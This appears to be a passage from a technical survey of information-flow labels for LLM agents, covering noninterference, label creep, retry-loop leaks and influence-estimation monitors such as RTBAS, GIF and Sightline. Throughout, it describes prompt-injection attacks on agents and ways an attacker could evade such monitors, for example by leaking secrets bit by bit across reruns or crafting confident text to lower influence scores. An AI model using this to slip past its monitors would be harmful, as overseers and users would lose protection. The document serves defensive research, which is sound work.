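Noninterference is the guarantee that changing untrusted inputs cannot change outputs labeled trusted or, for secrets, that changing secret inputs cannot change public outputs. The general definition uses a label m and an observer who sees only data labeled m or lower. If two starting states look the same to this observer, their results should too. In the shop example, m is T, the two states differ only in the web page, and the result is the refund.

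LLMbda needs a weaker version for two reasons. The model's replies are random, so the theorem has to compare probabilities instead of single results. Runs may also stop at a check or go on forever, and whether they do can depend on hidden data. The theorem is

C₀ ∼ₘ C₁ and e₀ ∼ₘ e₁ ⟹ ⟦pc ⊢ C₀, e₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦pc ⊢ C₁, e₁⟧ₘ

Here C is the labeled conversation, e is the program together with its data, and ∼ₘ means "looks the same to the observer at m". The double brackets stand for the probabilities of the outcomes that this observer can tell apart. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the run never finishes. The symbol ⌣ indicates that the two sets of probabilities are compatible, which means that some third set, adding up to at most 1, is at least as large as both in every entry.

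Suppose the agent gives these results with two different pages:

| | Refund | No refund | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Page B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The larger entries for the two finished outcomes, 0.6 and 0.4, add up to 1, so the theorem allows this difference. If every run finished, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 for page A and 0.5 and 0.5 for page B, the larger entries would add up to 1.1, and the theorem would rule out the difference. For programs that always finish, compatible probabilities must be equal. In general, the statistical distance between compatible probabilities (half the sum of the absolute differences) is at most the average probability of not finishing. In the table, both figures are 0.1.

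The proof gets the third set of probabilities from a modified run of the program. As soon as part of the computation gets a label the observer can't see, the modified run skips that part and substitutes a dummy value. Skipping can only make the program finish more often, so each probability is at least as large as the real one. Since the modified run never uses hidden data, it gives the same probabilities for both starting states.

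Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. The proof applies to the interpreter that actually calls the model, and it covers every LLMbda program, including those that generate code. However, the language's endorsement construct, discussed in a later section, gives up the trust half of the guarantee by design.

The theorem, like the least fixed point, requires every input to be declared. It models each reply as a random draw that depends only on the conversation, so it would not cover a model provider's memory feature that carried text between conversations.

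### Repeating a one-bit leak

The theorem allows a block to depend on hidden data, so someone who sees whether the agent was blocked can learn one bit about that data. A single leak of this kind is often tolerable, but *Multi-run security* (Birgisson and Sabelfeld, 2011) shows that repeated runs can reveal a whole secret. In its example, a program loops forever if `h && l` is nonzero, where h is a secret, l is a number the attacker supplies, and && compares them bit by bit. By choosing an l with a single bit set, the attacker learns the matching bit of h, so a 128-bit key takes 128 runs. Birgisson and Sabelfeld tried such a leak on a program that Jif, a security checker for Java, had certified. They extracted about one bit per second on an ordinary desktop computer, which is fast enough to obtain a credit card number in less than a minute.

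This leak depends on the attacker's input. A program that loops forever whenever h is nonzero reveals the same bit on every run, so repeating it reveals nothing new. Birgisson and Sabelfeld therefore let either secrets or attacker-controlled data affect whether a program finishes, but not both together. An agent whose labels track both secrecy and attacker influence has the information needed to apply this rule.

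Even a single run can reveal more than one bit if the program produces output as it goes. In *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, Askarov, Hunt and colleagues describe a program that prints 0, 1, 2 and so on, and hangs when it reaches the secret. The last number printed is the secret, yet the standard checkers accept the program. They prove that an attacker limited to one run can do no better than this kind of exhaustive search, which would find a four-digit PIN within 10,000 outputs but could not feasibly find a 128-bit key. Each email an agent sends or file it writes is also an output, so a blocked agent may already have revealed more than one bit.

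When a program fails in CaMeL, an outer loop asks the model for another attempt. Garby and colleagues object that this loop is ordinary Python code outside the interpreter that tracks labels. Each attempt starts with clean labels, even though the previous attempt's failure and error message may depend on secret or untrusted data. A loop that keeps rerunning a suitable program could extract a whole secret one bit at a time. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers acknowledge the problem and try to limit it by censorship, which reduces the leak but has no formal guarantee.

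The retry loop needs an equation like any other loop. Let A be the label of the conversation in which the model writes its attempts, and D the join of the labels on all the data an attempt may touch. The error goes back into the conversation, so

A = T ⊔ A ⊔ D

and the least solution is T ⊔ D. Starting each attempt with clean labels amounts to setting A = T and leaving out the error. With the correct equation, one failed attempt that touched a web page makes every later plan untrusted, and the agent may then be unable to complete the task.

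Garby and colleagues avoid this with a practice phase. The model writes and repairs its program against an artificial world, where every tool result is made up and therefore trusted, so D is T. Only the finished program runs on real data, and it gets no retry. Having no retry also avoids repeating side effects, such as a payment that went through before a later line failed. However, practice doesn't reveal every problem. For example, the artificial data carries no untrusted labels, so a violation of the label policy shows up only in the real run.

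SPA takes a blunter approach and bans second attempts. A developer could also limit the number of retries. If the loop stops at the first success and passes on only whether each attempt failed, five attempts have six possible outcomes, which convey at most about 2.6 bits. But a limit inside the agent doesn't stop a user or a scheduled job from restarting the whole agent. Those restarts form another loop, which the theorem for a single run doesn't cover.

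### A weaker guarantee, and when it is enough

Costa and colleagues chose not to enforce noninterference in FIDES, the agent they built on their label-tracking loop. They prove explicit secrecy, a property that Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues defined in 2016 for systems that track taint. It considers one path through the program at a time. Let g be the combined effect on the datastore of the steps a run has taken. The run satisfies explicit secrecy if

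d₁ =_L d₂ ⟹ g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

for its own starting datastore d₁ and every other datastore d₂, where =_L means that the two agree on all public variables. In words, the same steps applied to different secrets must leave the same public data. A path that copies an account balance into a public log violates this. An agent that writes "hello" to the log if the balance is high and "goodbye" if it is low satisfies it, because each path on its own writes a constant. The definition ignores what an observer can infer from which path the agent took, and it leaves out timing and the size of network messages. The proof also assumes a deterministic model.

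They settled on this for usability. Once a tool may have read a secret, any later action might depend on it, so full noninterference would essentially forbid every later call to a tool that may write public data. Costa and colleagues point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a tracking system for Android phones, accept the same compromise.

Garby and colleagues reply that explicit secrecy is weakest where data can become control and an attacker can leak information efficiently through control. Agents are such a case, because text the model reads determines which tools it calls. Costa and colleagues' trust policy addresses part of this danger by checking the label on the choice of tool as well as on the arguments. It therefore catches a consequential call that a web page prompted, but not a page's influence in preventing a call.

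How strong a guarantee the agent needs depends on who can shape its behavior and how often they can try:

| Guarantee | What it still lets through | Threat it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit secrecy | Which calls the agent made and in what order | Accidental or direct copying of data, when no attacker can watch the agent's choices |
| Noninterference that ignores whether runs finish | Whether a run finished, and how far it got | An attacker who can shape the program or the model's replies but can't cause many runs |
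| Noninterference that includes whether runs finish | Timing and other side channels | An attacker who can shape the program and rerun it at will |

Bay and Askarov make a similar distinction in *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification*. Untrusted code needs the strongest guarantee, while the weaker kind of noninterference may be enough for code that developers trust not to exploit such leaks aggressively. The strongest guarantee is hard to enforce without rejecting useful programs, and typical methods ban secrets from loop conditions.

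The choice may also differ between the secrecy and trust halves of a label. Leaked bits of a secret can't be taken back, and they accumulate. On the trust side, a stranger who can only make a run fail can delay a refund but can't redirect it, and staff can complete the refund by hand. But if an untracked retry loop responds to the failure by trying a different plan, the stranger can influence which plan the agent carries out.

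## Label creep and how it is measured

Tracking influence through branches and retries closes leaks, but it also raises labels, which limits what the agent can do. A blocked action can have any of three causes, each with a different remedy.

### Why a label is high

A programmer might ask a coding agent to install a library by following the instructions on the vendor's website. The commands come from the website, so the label U on them is correct. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists following outside documentation as a legitimate task that conservative restrictions can block. A more accurate label wouldn't help, because the untrusted influence is real and the user requested it.

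Over-tainting means giving data a higher label than the influences on it justify. Suppose a tool returns a customer's order as one record, with the price from the shop's database and a comment typed by the customer. If the tool labels the whole record U, the price is treated as untrusted too, although the customer cannot change it. A program that passes only the price to the refund tool is then blocked without justification. The default rule for model calls can also over-taint, but over-tainting is much harder to establish for a model than for a database field.

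Label creep is the rise of labels over a run until they block useful actions. It needs no mistake in any label. Suppose the shop's agent keeps a case file and adds one item to it on each turn:

```
file := file + item
```

The shop lets staff, its own database and the customer influence a refund, but not the web. The refund tool takes the whole file as input.

| Turn | Source of the new item | Label of `file` | Refund |
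|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | staff | {staff} | allowed |
| 2 | order database | {staff, database} | allowed |
| 3 | customer's email | {staff, database, customer} | allowed |
| 4 | courier's tracking page | {staff, database, customer, web} | blocked |
| 5 | staff | {staff, database, customer, web} | blocked |

The program only appends text, so each label lists exactly the sources whose words are in the file. Even if staff write on turn 5 that the refund should go ahead, the agent can't issue it.

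Over-tainting is an error in one label at one moment, whereas creep develops over a sequence of labels. The two often occur together. If a tool had wrongly added "web" to the order record on turn 2, refunds would have stopped two turns sooner, because the join carries forward excess labels as well as justified ones. But the table contains no such errors, so correcting over-tainting would not change it.

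Papers use "label creep" in different senses. Buiras and colleagues use it for a current label that has risen until the computation can do no useful work, which is the meaning here. *Sightline* (2026) uses it for over-tainting, in which a conservative merge attaches labels from inputs that do not reach the model's output. The paper presents a method for estimating which inputs do reach it. With an agent built on Qwen3-8B, the method removed 50.0% of the excess labels, with an episode miss rate of 3.9%. The 50.0% figure doesn't measure how much longer an agent could work before its labels blocked it.

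### Systems whose labels only rose

In *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of three decades of research, Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) use "label creep" for the effect of labels that can only go up. They find it in two places. The first is the label on the running process, which a monitor can keep raised after a branch on secret data, as LIO does, to close Fenton's leak. The second is the label on stored data. When a program writes a value to a variable with a different label, the monitors they describe keep the higher of the two labels, so a variable that once held a secret stays labeled secret even after the program overwrites it with a zero.

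Sabelfeld and Myers conclude that label creep makes run-time labeling too restrictive for general use, and credit the point to a 1982 textbook by Denning. They prefer static checking, which can restore the earlier control label after a branch because it has examined both paths. Static checking is hard to apply to a model's choice of tool calls.

The behavior is older than the name. In 1969, Weissman, in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*, described a computer system for classified government and military work. Each file had one of four levels, from unclassified to top secret, and a set of up to 16 compartments that restricted access further. For each job, the system kept a running history of the files the job had opened:

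```
A(0) = lowest level      A(e) = max( A(e−1), level of the eth file )
C(0) = ∅                 C(e) = C(e−1) ∪ compartments of the eth file
```

Weissman called the pair the security "high-water mark", after the ring that shows how high the water in a bathtub has been. The mark follows the same formula as an agent's context label, Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ ⊔ sₙ, with opened files in place of tool results. The level could rise at most three times and the compartments could grow at most 16 times, so the mark could go up at most 19 times in a job. The job's own clearance limited how high the mark could go but provided no way to lower it.

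The system classified each file at the current mark when a job created it and again when the job closed it. Weissman presented this as a way around a dispute between operations staff, who feared overclassifying too many files, and security officers, who feared underclassifying too many. Weissman reported that the scheme rarely classified a file too low but tended to classify it too high if the job created it late. This was partly creep, because the mark had risen by then, and partly over-tainting, because the system assumed that every file the job had opened influenced every new one.

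Denning grouped ADEPT-50 in 1976 with other designs whose labels do not fall:

| Design | Label of stored data | Label of the running process |
|---|---|---|
| ADEPT-50 | does not fall | rises with the files the process opens |
| Rotenberg's Privacy Restriction Processor | does not fall | rises with the data the process reads |
| Jones and Lipton's high-water-mark mechanism | does not fall | does not fall |
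| Jones and Lipton's surveillance mechanism | can fall when less sensitive data replaces the contents | does not fall |

The last row is closest to the monitor of Costa and colleagues.

The first two designs were not secure, even though their labels never fell. Denning split Fenton's program between two consecutive processes that share a variable. The first process ends with a high label, but the second starts with a fresh one, and the secret leaks through the choice not to write. Denning also pointed out that a process with top-secret clearance in ADEPT-50 could write anything it had read to an existing file of a lower class. ADEPT-50's users therefore had overclassified files and still lacked full protection.

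Fixing a leak can cause label creep. Buiras and colleagues add automatic upgrades to LIO, their library with one floating label per computation. Just before the floating label rises, the upgrade raises the label of every changeable variable below the new level, so that the computation can still write to them. This is secure and saves the programmer from placing upgrades by hand, but it also raises the labels of variables that the computation never touches afterwards. To limit this, they add a block in which the programmer declares which variables' labels may rise. Code inside the block can't access the other variables.

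### The label creep ratio in JavaScript programs

These accounts describe creep without counting it. Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript*, measured it in 56 programs with known security problems, such as letting an outsider run code on a server or exposing uninitialized memory. Each program had a policy naming its sources and sinks, and every value was either sensitive (secret or untrusted) or not. Their measure is the label creep ratio:

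```
        sensitive variables and fields ever assigned
LCR = ------------------------------------------------
            variables and fields ever assigned
```

One study also describes label creep as the number of assignments of sensitive values divided by the total number of assignments. Its monitor let the program continue where an ordinary monitor would have stopped it, so the ratio could be tracked to the end of the run.

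The ratio rose steadily in most of the programs. Its maximum averaged 20% under the strictest tracking. Staicu and colleagues call this figure relatively low and attribute it to policies aimed at one known problem per program. A policy that marked every outside input as untrusted would presumably have given a higher figure.

Unlike an agent's context label, the ratio can fall. Staicu and colleagues explain that a variable's label may change during the run, so a program can replace a sensitive value with a harmless one. The ratio also falls when a program makes more assignments that aren't sensitive. If 3 of a program's first 10 assignments are sensitive, the ratio is 30%. After 10 more assignments of plain constants to new variables, it is 15%, although the three sensitive variables haven't changed. A falling ratio therefore doesn't show that any action has become possible again.

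Staicu and colleagues compared monitors that track more or less of the influence through branches:

| Monitor | Influence it tracks | Label creep ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Taint tracking | copied data only | 45.4% lower than with observable tracking |
| Observable tracking | also assignments in branches the run takes | 0.3% lower than with permissive upgrade |
| Permissive upgrade | also assignments in branches the run skips | average maximum of 20% |

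The 45.4% must be a relative difference, because the ratio itself was seldom that high. Nearly all the extra creep came from the branches the run took. Covering the skipped branches added little to the ratio but caused needless stops. On average, the no-sensitive-upgrade rule raised 5.46 times as many alarms as Austin and Flanagan's permissive version, and even most of the permissive version's alarms did not correspond to a flow from a source to a sink.

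One of the programs, a library that parses database queries, shows how a higher ratio leads to false alarms. The library tests whether the query is a function and, inside that branch, stores two constants. Observable tracking marks both constants as sensitive. If the library later ran one of them as code, the monitor would report a code injection attack, which would be a false alarm because the attacker could control only whether the constant ran, not its contents. A similar alarm might be correct for a refund agent, because a stranger could carry out an attack just by deciding whether a fixed refund goes out.

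Taint tracking was enough to detect every integrity problem in the sample, and observable tracking detected all the problems. The programs that needed observable tracking were browser scripts that identify visitors or find out which sites they have visited, and these may be malicious by design. Most of the others were written in good faith but contained mistakes. An agent fits neither group well because its developer is honest, but strangers write some of the text that determines what it does next.

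The ratio counts both creep and over-tainting. The monitor usually joined the labels of all the arguments to a built-in function when it could not follow the function's code, as the default rule does for a model call. The researchers wrote more precise rules for some common functions and chose programs with few calls that the monitor could not follow, but an agent consists largely of such calls. In an agent with a single conversation, the ratio for its responses would depend mostly on when the first untrusted result entered the conversation.

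### Simulated teams of agents

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied how much of this loss a developer can avoid by dividing the work among agents. Their simulator contains no language model. Each task is a set of tool calls, some of which depend on the results of others, with no circular dependencies. The simulator assigns each call to an agent at random. Certain calls bring in a high-sensitivity label, and everything else starts with a low one.

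The agents are stateful, so each keeps its label from one call to the next. When an agent receives a result, its new label is the join of its old label and the result's label, so an agent's label never falls. If two agents have no direct link, the result travels by the shortest route through other agents, and those agents take on the result's label too.

The measure of damage is

```
utility loss = high-sensitivity tool calls / all tool calls
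```

where a high-sensitivity call is one that brings in the high label or runs while its agent has it. Excess loss is the difference between this figure and the loss for the same task on an ideal network, which directly links exactly those agents that need each other's results.

Suppose five agents are connected in a ring. Agent 1 reads a payroll file that agent 3 needs, and the file passes through agent 2. Agent 2 doesn't need the file but now has a high label, so all its later calls count as losses. If it has three calls left in a 20-call task, those losses amount to 15 percentage points. In a mesh, where every agent is linked to every other, agent 1 sends the file directly to agent 3 and agent 2 keeps its low label.

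In the main experiments, Gregory and colleagues ran 1,000 random tasks of 20 calls each on ten networks. These were the ideal network, a mesh, a ring, a star with an orchestrator at its hub, a hierarchy with two managers under a supervisor, and five random networks. The order of the calls affects how far a label spreads, so they sampled up to 10,000 orders per task, or about 10 million runs on each network.

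With five agents and four sensitive calls, the excess losses were about:

| Network | Excess loss | Equivalent in a 20-call task |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 5 points | 1 call |
| Hierarchy | 4 points | 0.8 calls |
| Ring | 3 points | 0.6 calls |

The mesh did as well as the ideal network. A star does badly because the hub works like a single shared conversation. Once a sensitive result passes through the hub, the hub is labelled high, and under the join rule so is everything it forwards afterwards.

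These differences are small compared with the 20% loss that no network can prevent, because four of the 20 calls are sensitive before any label spreads. A single agent making all 20 calls loses every call from the first sensitive one onwards. If the four sensitive calls fall at random places in the order, the first comes on average at position 21/5 = 4.2, so an average of 16.8 calls are high and the loss is 84%. This suggests that dividing the work at all matters more than the exact shape of the network.

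Networks with higher density, the share of possible links that exist, lost less utility. The rank correlation between density and utility loss was −0.96. The average number of steps between two agents correlated with loss at 0.87 when 10 calls were sensitive. Both correlations are based on only nine networks, regardless of the number of runs, and density doesn't fully explain the loss. With routing agents counted, the star has a third of its possible links and the hierarchy has a quarter, yet the star had the larger excess loss. One likely reason is that two agents under the same manager can exchange results without involving the other half of the hierarchy.

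With 10 sensitive calls, utility loss also fell on every network as the number of agents rose from 5 to 20, because each agent's separate context keeps some calls away from the high label. Excess loss mostly rose on the star, ring and hierarchy, which improved less than the ideal network did. Adding agents also creates more links to monitor, from 10 in a mesh of 5 agents to 190 in a mesh of 20.

Gregory and colleagues suggest sparse random networks as a compromise, and note that one type needs 70% fewer links than a mesh on average. That average includes networks in which some agents can't reach the others. The connected five-agent example they tested had a density of 0.7, which means only 30% fewer links than a mesh.

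Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents, such as one that handles all the banking, reduced utility loss on every network. Excess loss rose, however, because the ideal network improved the most. A developer who looked only at excess loss would wrongly conclude that the grouping had made things worse.

Gregory and colleagues conclude that the layout can reduce the loss but not remove it, so agents also need a safe way to lower labels. Their ideal network is a limit only for agents that keep one context throughout. If each call ran in its own context, a call would be labeled high only when it was sensitive or used results that traced back to a sensitive call, and the remaining loss would come from the task itself.

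The simulation also omits things that could make creep worse in practice. Its tasks end after 20 calls, while an agent with lasting memory can carry a label from one task into the next. Results never return to an earlier step in the simulation, but they do in the support agent. The simulation also has only two labels, so an agent goes from low to high in one step, whereas labels made of sets of sources would let it lose some permissions and keep others. Gregory and colleagues plan to test the trends on real agents.

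### Blocked calls and harmful calls

The label creep ratio counts labels, and utility loss counts calls made under a high label, but neither counts blocked actions. A 20-call task may have a utility loss of 95% and still finish normally, if its 19 calls under a high label are all searches that no policy restricts. Another 20-call task may have a loss of 5% and fail, because its only call under a high label is the email the user wanted sent, and a policy blocks it.

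Counting blocked calls would bring the measures closer to what users notice, but it would not show whether those calls would have done harm. In Girrens and Wang's invoice example, the check stops the payment whether the account number belongs to the supplier or to an attacker. Both cases add one to the count, though only the second block prevents harm. A monitor that labeled everything trusted would stop no attacks, yet its label creep ratio and utility loss would both be zero.

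Telling the two cases apart requires runs in which the attack calls are known. The SPA tests used such runs and reported completed tasks and successful attacks separately. *Sightline* also checked 34 calls that carried out an attack. After the method had removed half the excess labels, a policy that blocked consequential calls with an untrusted label blocked all 34. If the 34 calls were independent samples, that result would still be compatible with a true miss rate as high as 8%.

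Even these tests don't measure the balance for an agent in use, which depends on how often attacks occur. If one untrusted page in a thousand were hostile, a rule that blocked a payment after every untrusted page would stop 999 harmless payments for each attack. With the same labels, that might be acceptable for large bank transfers but not for five-euro refunds.

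## Estimating which inputs influenced the model's output

Any token in a model's context may affect any token of its answer, so the default rule joins all the labels in the context. This accounts for every labeled input, but it over-taints the answer whenever part of the context had no influence on it.

*Sightline* reports that, across model calls in open-source programs, 12% to 14% of the values inserted into prompts did not reach the output, because the model ignored them, lacked the context to use them or refused the request. A value counts as reaching the output if the output copies or transforms it, or if it determines a decision there. By that measure, the default rule is right about roughly seven inputs in eight. Its errors still matter, because a single untrusted input makes the whole answer untrusted.

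Before a tool runs, a program can act on an estimate of influence in two ways. It can query the model again without the inputs it judged unnecessary, or it can keep the original answer and drop those inputs' labels. A wrong estimate mostly reduces the answer's quality if the program queries the model again, but it produces a false label if the program keeps the original answer.

### Querying the model again with fewer inputs

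*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that keeps only the influential inputs and regenerates the answer from them. Suppose a search for the population of New York returns one trusted page and one untrusted page, and the model answers from both. If the trusted page alone makes that answer nearly as likely as both pages together do, the program discards the answer, queries the model with only the trusted page, and labels the new answer T.

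The test for "nearly as likely" uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. Let C be the documents in the context, y the first answer, and C′ the documents whose labels are at or below some lower label L′. The program accepts L′ if

PPL(y | C′) − PPL(y | C) ≤ λ

where λ is a tolerance the developer sets. The search starts at the label of the full context and moves down the lattice as long as the condition holds. It may end with several labels, none below another, and the application then chooses one.

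The search is sure to find all the lowest acceptable labels only if adding documents never makes y less likely. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that this condition fails in practice, since irrelevant text can distract a model. The resulting mistakes don't make the label unsafe, because the model writes the final answer from a query containing only documents at or below L′. An instruction hidden in an excluded page therefore can't affect the answer's wording.

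The tests used Llama-2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. In the largest search, each context held 14 documents with separate labels, giving 16,384 possible combinations. The method found exactly the right set of lowest labels for 86% of questions. Asking the model which documents it had used worked for only 2% of questions with the smaller model and 13% with the larger.

The method worked less well on ordinary prose. On questions about pairs of reliable and unreliable news articles, it lowered the label in 57% of the possible cases with the smaller model and 39% with the larger. In 20 hand-written agent conversations where the untrusted source was unnecessary, it lowered the label in 17 and 19 cases respectively, and the new answers matched the reference answers about as well as the old ones. In 20 others the answer needed the untrusted source, and leaving it out reduced the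 match by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The results also depended heavily on λ, and the best value differed between datasets.

RTBAS, which Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, built for agents that call tools, replaces the search with a single screening step. On each turn:

1. A screener picks out the parts of the history that are relevant to the next step.
2. The program joins the labels of those parts into a label l.
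3. It redacts everything in the history whose label is not at or below l.
4. The model chooses its tool calls from the redacted history.
5. The program checks each call against the policy using l, and asks the user about any call the policy forbids.

The tool's result is then labeled with the join of its own label and l. The screener is either a second language model that reads the history or a small neural network that uses attention scores, which estimate how strongly each input token influences each output token.

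Zhong and colleagues report that RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policy in AgentDojo's 629 attack cases. Compared with an undefended agent under the same attacks, task completion fell by less than 1% with the model-based screener and 3% with the attention-based one. Without attacks, it fell by 10% and 7.4%, respectively. Completion dropped to 22% and 33% on Slack tasks, which often require an agent to act on what it reads on a website. These runs skipped forbidden calls instead of asking a user, so letting a user approve legitimate calls would recover some of the loss. Both versions roughly doubled the time and cost of banking tasks.

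The result depends on correct labels. In one AgentDojo case, the possible injection was in text labeled trusted, so RTBAS did not track it. RTBAS also treats unlabeled text as trusted and public, whereas Siddiqui and colleagues suggest giving unlabeled documents the highest label.

Zhong and colleagues argue that a mistaken screener can't compromise security, because the model never sees the redacted text. Their argument covers the wording of the answer but not the choice of what to redact, as an example constructed for this report shows. Suppose the history contains a shop's order database, which says a parcel arrived, a customer's email, which says it didn't, and an unrelated web page. If the screener keeps only the database, the model writes "no refund" with the label {database}. If it keeps only the email, the model writes "refund" with the label {customer}. The shop lets both sources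 influence refunds, but an instruction on the web page may have influenced the screener's choice, and neither label includes the web. This is an implicit flow, and Siddiqui and colleagues' choice among several lowest labels allows it too.

The problem is much smaller with only two labels, because there is a single set of trusted inputs and the page can't select between two trusted answers. It can only keep the answer from being labeled trusted, a risk that Siddiqui and colleagues recognize and call a degradation-of-service attack. They also point out that if the required label for a sink is known in advance, the program can skip the search and retrieve only documents at or below that label. Untrusted text then doesn't affect the selection.

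Siddiqui and colleagues ran no attacks, and Zhong and colleagues used AgentDojo's standard ones. Neither group tested text written specifically to mislead the selection step.

### Keeping the answer and dropping labels

Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, measure how much a small change to a passage would change the model's next token. A model represents each input token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Imagine adding random noise E, with variance τ, to the embeddings of one passage and then observing the next token Y. The mutual information I(E; Y) is the amount that Y reveals about the noise, and it is zero if the passage has no effect. Computing it exactly is impractical, so they prove an upper bound:

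I(E; Y) ≤ ½ log det(1 + τM) + o(τ),  with M = JᵀWᵀFWJ

Here 1 is the identity matrix, and o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. J is the Jacobian, a table of derivatives showing how the model's final internal state responds to the embeddings. W converts that state into a score for each possible next token. F = diag(p) − ppᵀ describes how the token probabilities p respond to the scores. The program estimates a simpler upper bound on the logarithmic term, τ/2 times the sum of M's diagonal entries. This estimate takes only a few passes through the model with random vectors.

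Štorek and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, but it covers only how small changes around one particular prompt affect one token. A stranger who controls a web page can replace whole paragraphs. For example, suppose the model answers yes or no, with probability p for yes, and the noise shifts the difference between the two scores one for one. Then the measured influence is M = p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 when the model is undecided to about 0.001 when p is 0.999, even if changing "approved" to "rejected" on the page would reverse the answer.

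*Sightline* raises this objection to gradient-based measures in general, and it affects many calls. For one in five outputs from Qwen3-8B, all other tokens together had less than 1% of the probability. A label that relies on the theorem in *GIF* can therefore be wrong even if the theorem is correct.

In the complete system, the program ranks the passages in the context by their influence on a proposed tool call. It shows the one to three most influential passages to a second model, which allows or denies the call. This check can stop an action before it happens, but the theorem doesn't cover the cutoff or the second model's decision.

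Štorek and colleagues first tested the ranking alone, on AgentDojo, on a set of attacks through tools called MSB, and on AgentDAM, which tests whether web-browsing agents leak private data. The test assumed knowledge of which tokens were injected or private, and checked how many of them appeared among the 50 highest-ranked. The figures below are the chance that a run with a violation scores higher than one without, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

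| Benchmark | GIF | Attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| MSB | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The attention column reports results from Štorek and colleagues' reimplementation of the RTBAS method. The comparison covers only the rankings and leaves out the redaction that RTBAS relies on for safety.

When a second model judged only the top-ranked passages, it did as well as or better than, or about as well as, the same model reading the entire run, with as little as 27% of the tokens. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could also rank passages from the runs of a model 200 times larger, with almost no change in detection. Using the smaller model reduces the computation needed, but the proof applies only to the model whose derivatives the program computes. None of the tests included an attacker who knew how the ranking worked. Such an attacker might try text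 that makes the model very certain, because certainty lowers the score.

*Sightline* starts from attention, which moves information between token positions in a transformer, the usual design for language models. Each attention head gives every earlier position a weight. The derivative of the head's output at position t with respect to position s contains the weight a_ts as a factor, so a small change at s can't pass through a head that gives s no weight. The paper extends this bound across all layers.

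The bound alone rarely rules anything out, because models attend at least slightly to every inserted value. They also attend to text they don't use, so *Sightline* trains a classifier on labeled calls to distinguish use from attention. It sets the classifier's cutoff with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labeled examples to limit the error rate in advance.

The method guarantees that, on average over call sites (places in a program that query a model), the chance of missing a randomly chosen real influence is at most a chosen α. With α set to 1%, the method missed about 1% of real influences in repositories it had not seen and removed 44% to 66% of the spurious ones, depending on the model. It took at most 0.2 seconds per call, so a monitor could run it after the model answers and before the tool runs.

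An average of 1% still allows the method to miss the same influence every time at one call site. The guarantee also requires new call sites to come from the same distribution as the labeled ones. The labeled sites came from ordinary open-source programs, so text an attacker wrote to evade the classifier would not meet that condition.

A more obvious test is to remove an input and see whether the answer changes, but this fails when content is duplicated. If an email and a web page give the same delivery date, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so testing them one at a time would make it look as if neither influenced the answer. On duplicated content, *Sightline* scored 0.99 to 1.00 at separating real from spurious influences, using the measure in the table above, while removal scored 0.54 to 0.69.

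### Analysis that does not block

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai et al., 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines the log of a finished run. It builds a graph of tool calls and memory operations, and saves labels with stored text so that they persist across sessions. For each sink call, it then looks for signs of the untrusted sources that lead to it. It checks for a unique marker it had added to the source, for overlapping wording, and for similar meaning, in the whole source and in short sections of it.

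If it finds none, it prompts a language model to predict whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had contained something neutral. This can reveal an implicit flow, such as when a search result causes the agent to send data to an outside address instead of running a program locally.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contained a real influence. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 influences and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES, the agent by Costa and colleagues, found 108 and raised 106 false alarms.

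Both results need some caution. NeuroTaint raised false alarms in all 14 scenarios where the output merely shared a topic with an untrusted source, so an agent that spends all day researching one subject might set off many more. FIDES raised no alarms in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. A rule that joins every label in the context should not miss a labeled source, so these misses suggest absent labels or a problem in the test setup.

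NeuroTaint has no formal guarantee, and its similarity thresholds are fixed by hand. Cai and colleagues exclude attacks that use images or disguised characters, and did not test an attacker who tries to stay below the thresholds. The log can help staff find which stored notes came from a hostile page, but only after the agent has acted.

Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the NL/PL Divide*, analyze program code instead of logs. Code analyzers lack input-output summaries (data-flow summaries) for model calls, so they create them. A language model guesses a plausible value for each slot in a prompt, another query generates an output, and a model assigns each input-output pair to one of 24 categories, such as "translation", "binary decision" or "ignored". Xu and colleagues categorized 9,083 pairs from 4,154 Python files.

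Filtering by category and then checking the remaining pairs with a language model gave an F1 score of 92.3% on 353 expert-annotated pairs. Xu and colleagues also used the summaries for slicing, which finds all the code that could affect a chosen point in a program. In files where the model ignored some input, the slices became 15% smaller on average.

The summaries have no error bound, and they describe the values the model guessed. Hostile input may affect the output differently. For example, a program might normally reduce a product review to a star rating, but a review containing an injected instruction could determine the entire output.

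### Graded labels

These methods produce scores or levels, which raises the possibility of labels that say how much an untrusted source influenced a text. Xu and colleagues sort their categories by how much of the input survives:

| Level | What survives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | exact wording | the reply repeats a phrase from the customer's email |
| 3 | meaning | a paraphrase or translation |
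| 2 | main points | a two-sentence summary of a long document |
| 1 | a single signal | a star rating or a yes-or-no decision |
| 0 | nothing | an input the model ignored |

Such a scale works better for protecting secrets than for deciding what to trust. A yes-or-no answer based on a confidential report reveals at most one bit about it, which may be acceptable if nobody can ask many times. But one bit is enough to decide a refund at the shop, so a web page that determines only whether the answer is "yes" or "no" has full control over the payment, even though it is at level 1.

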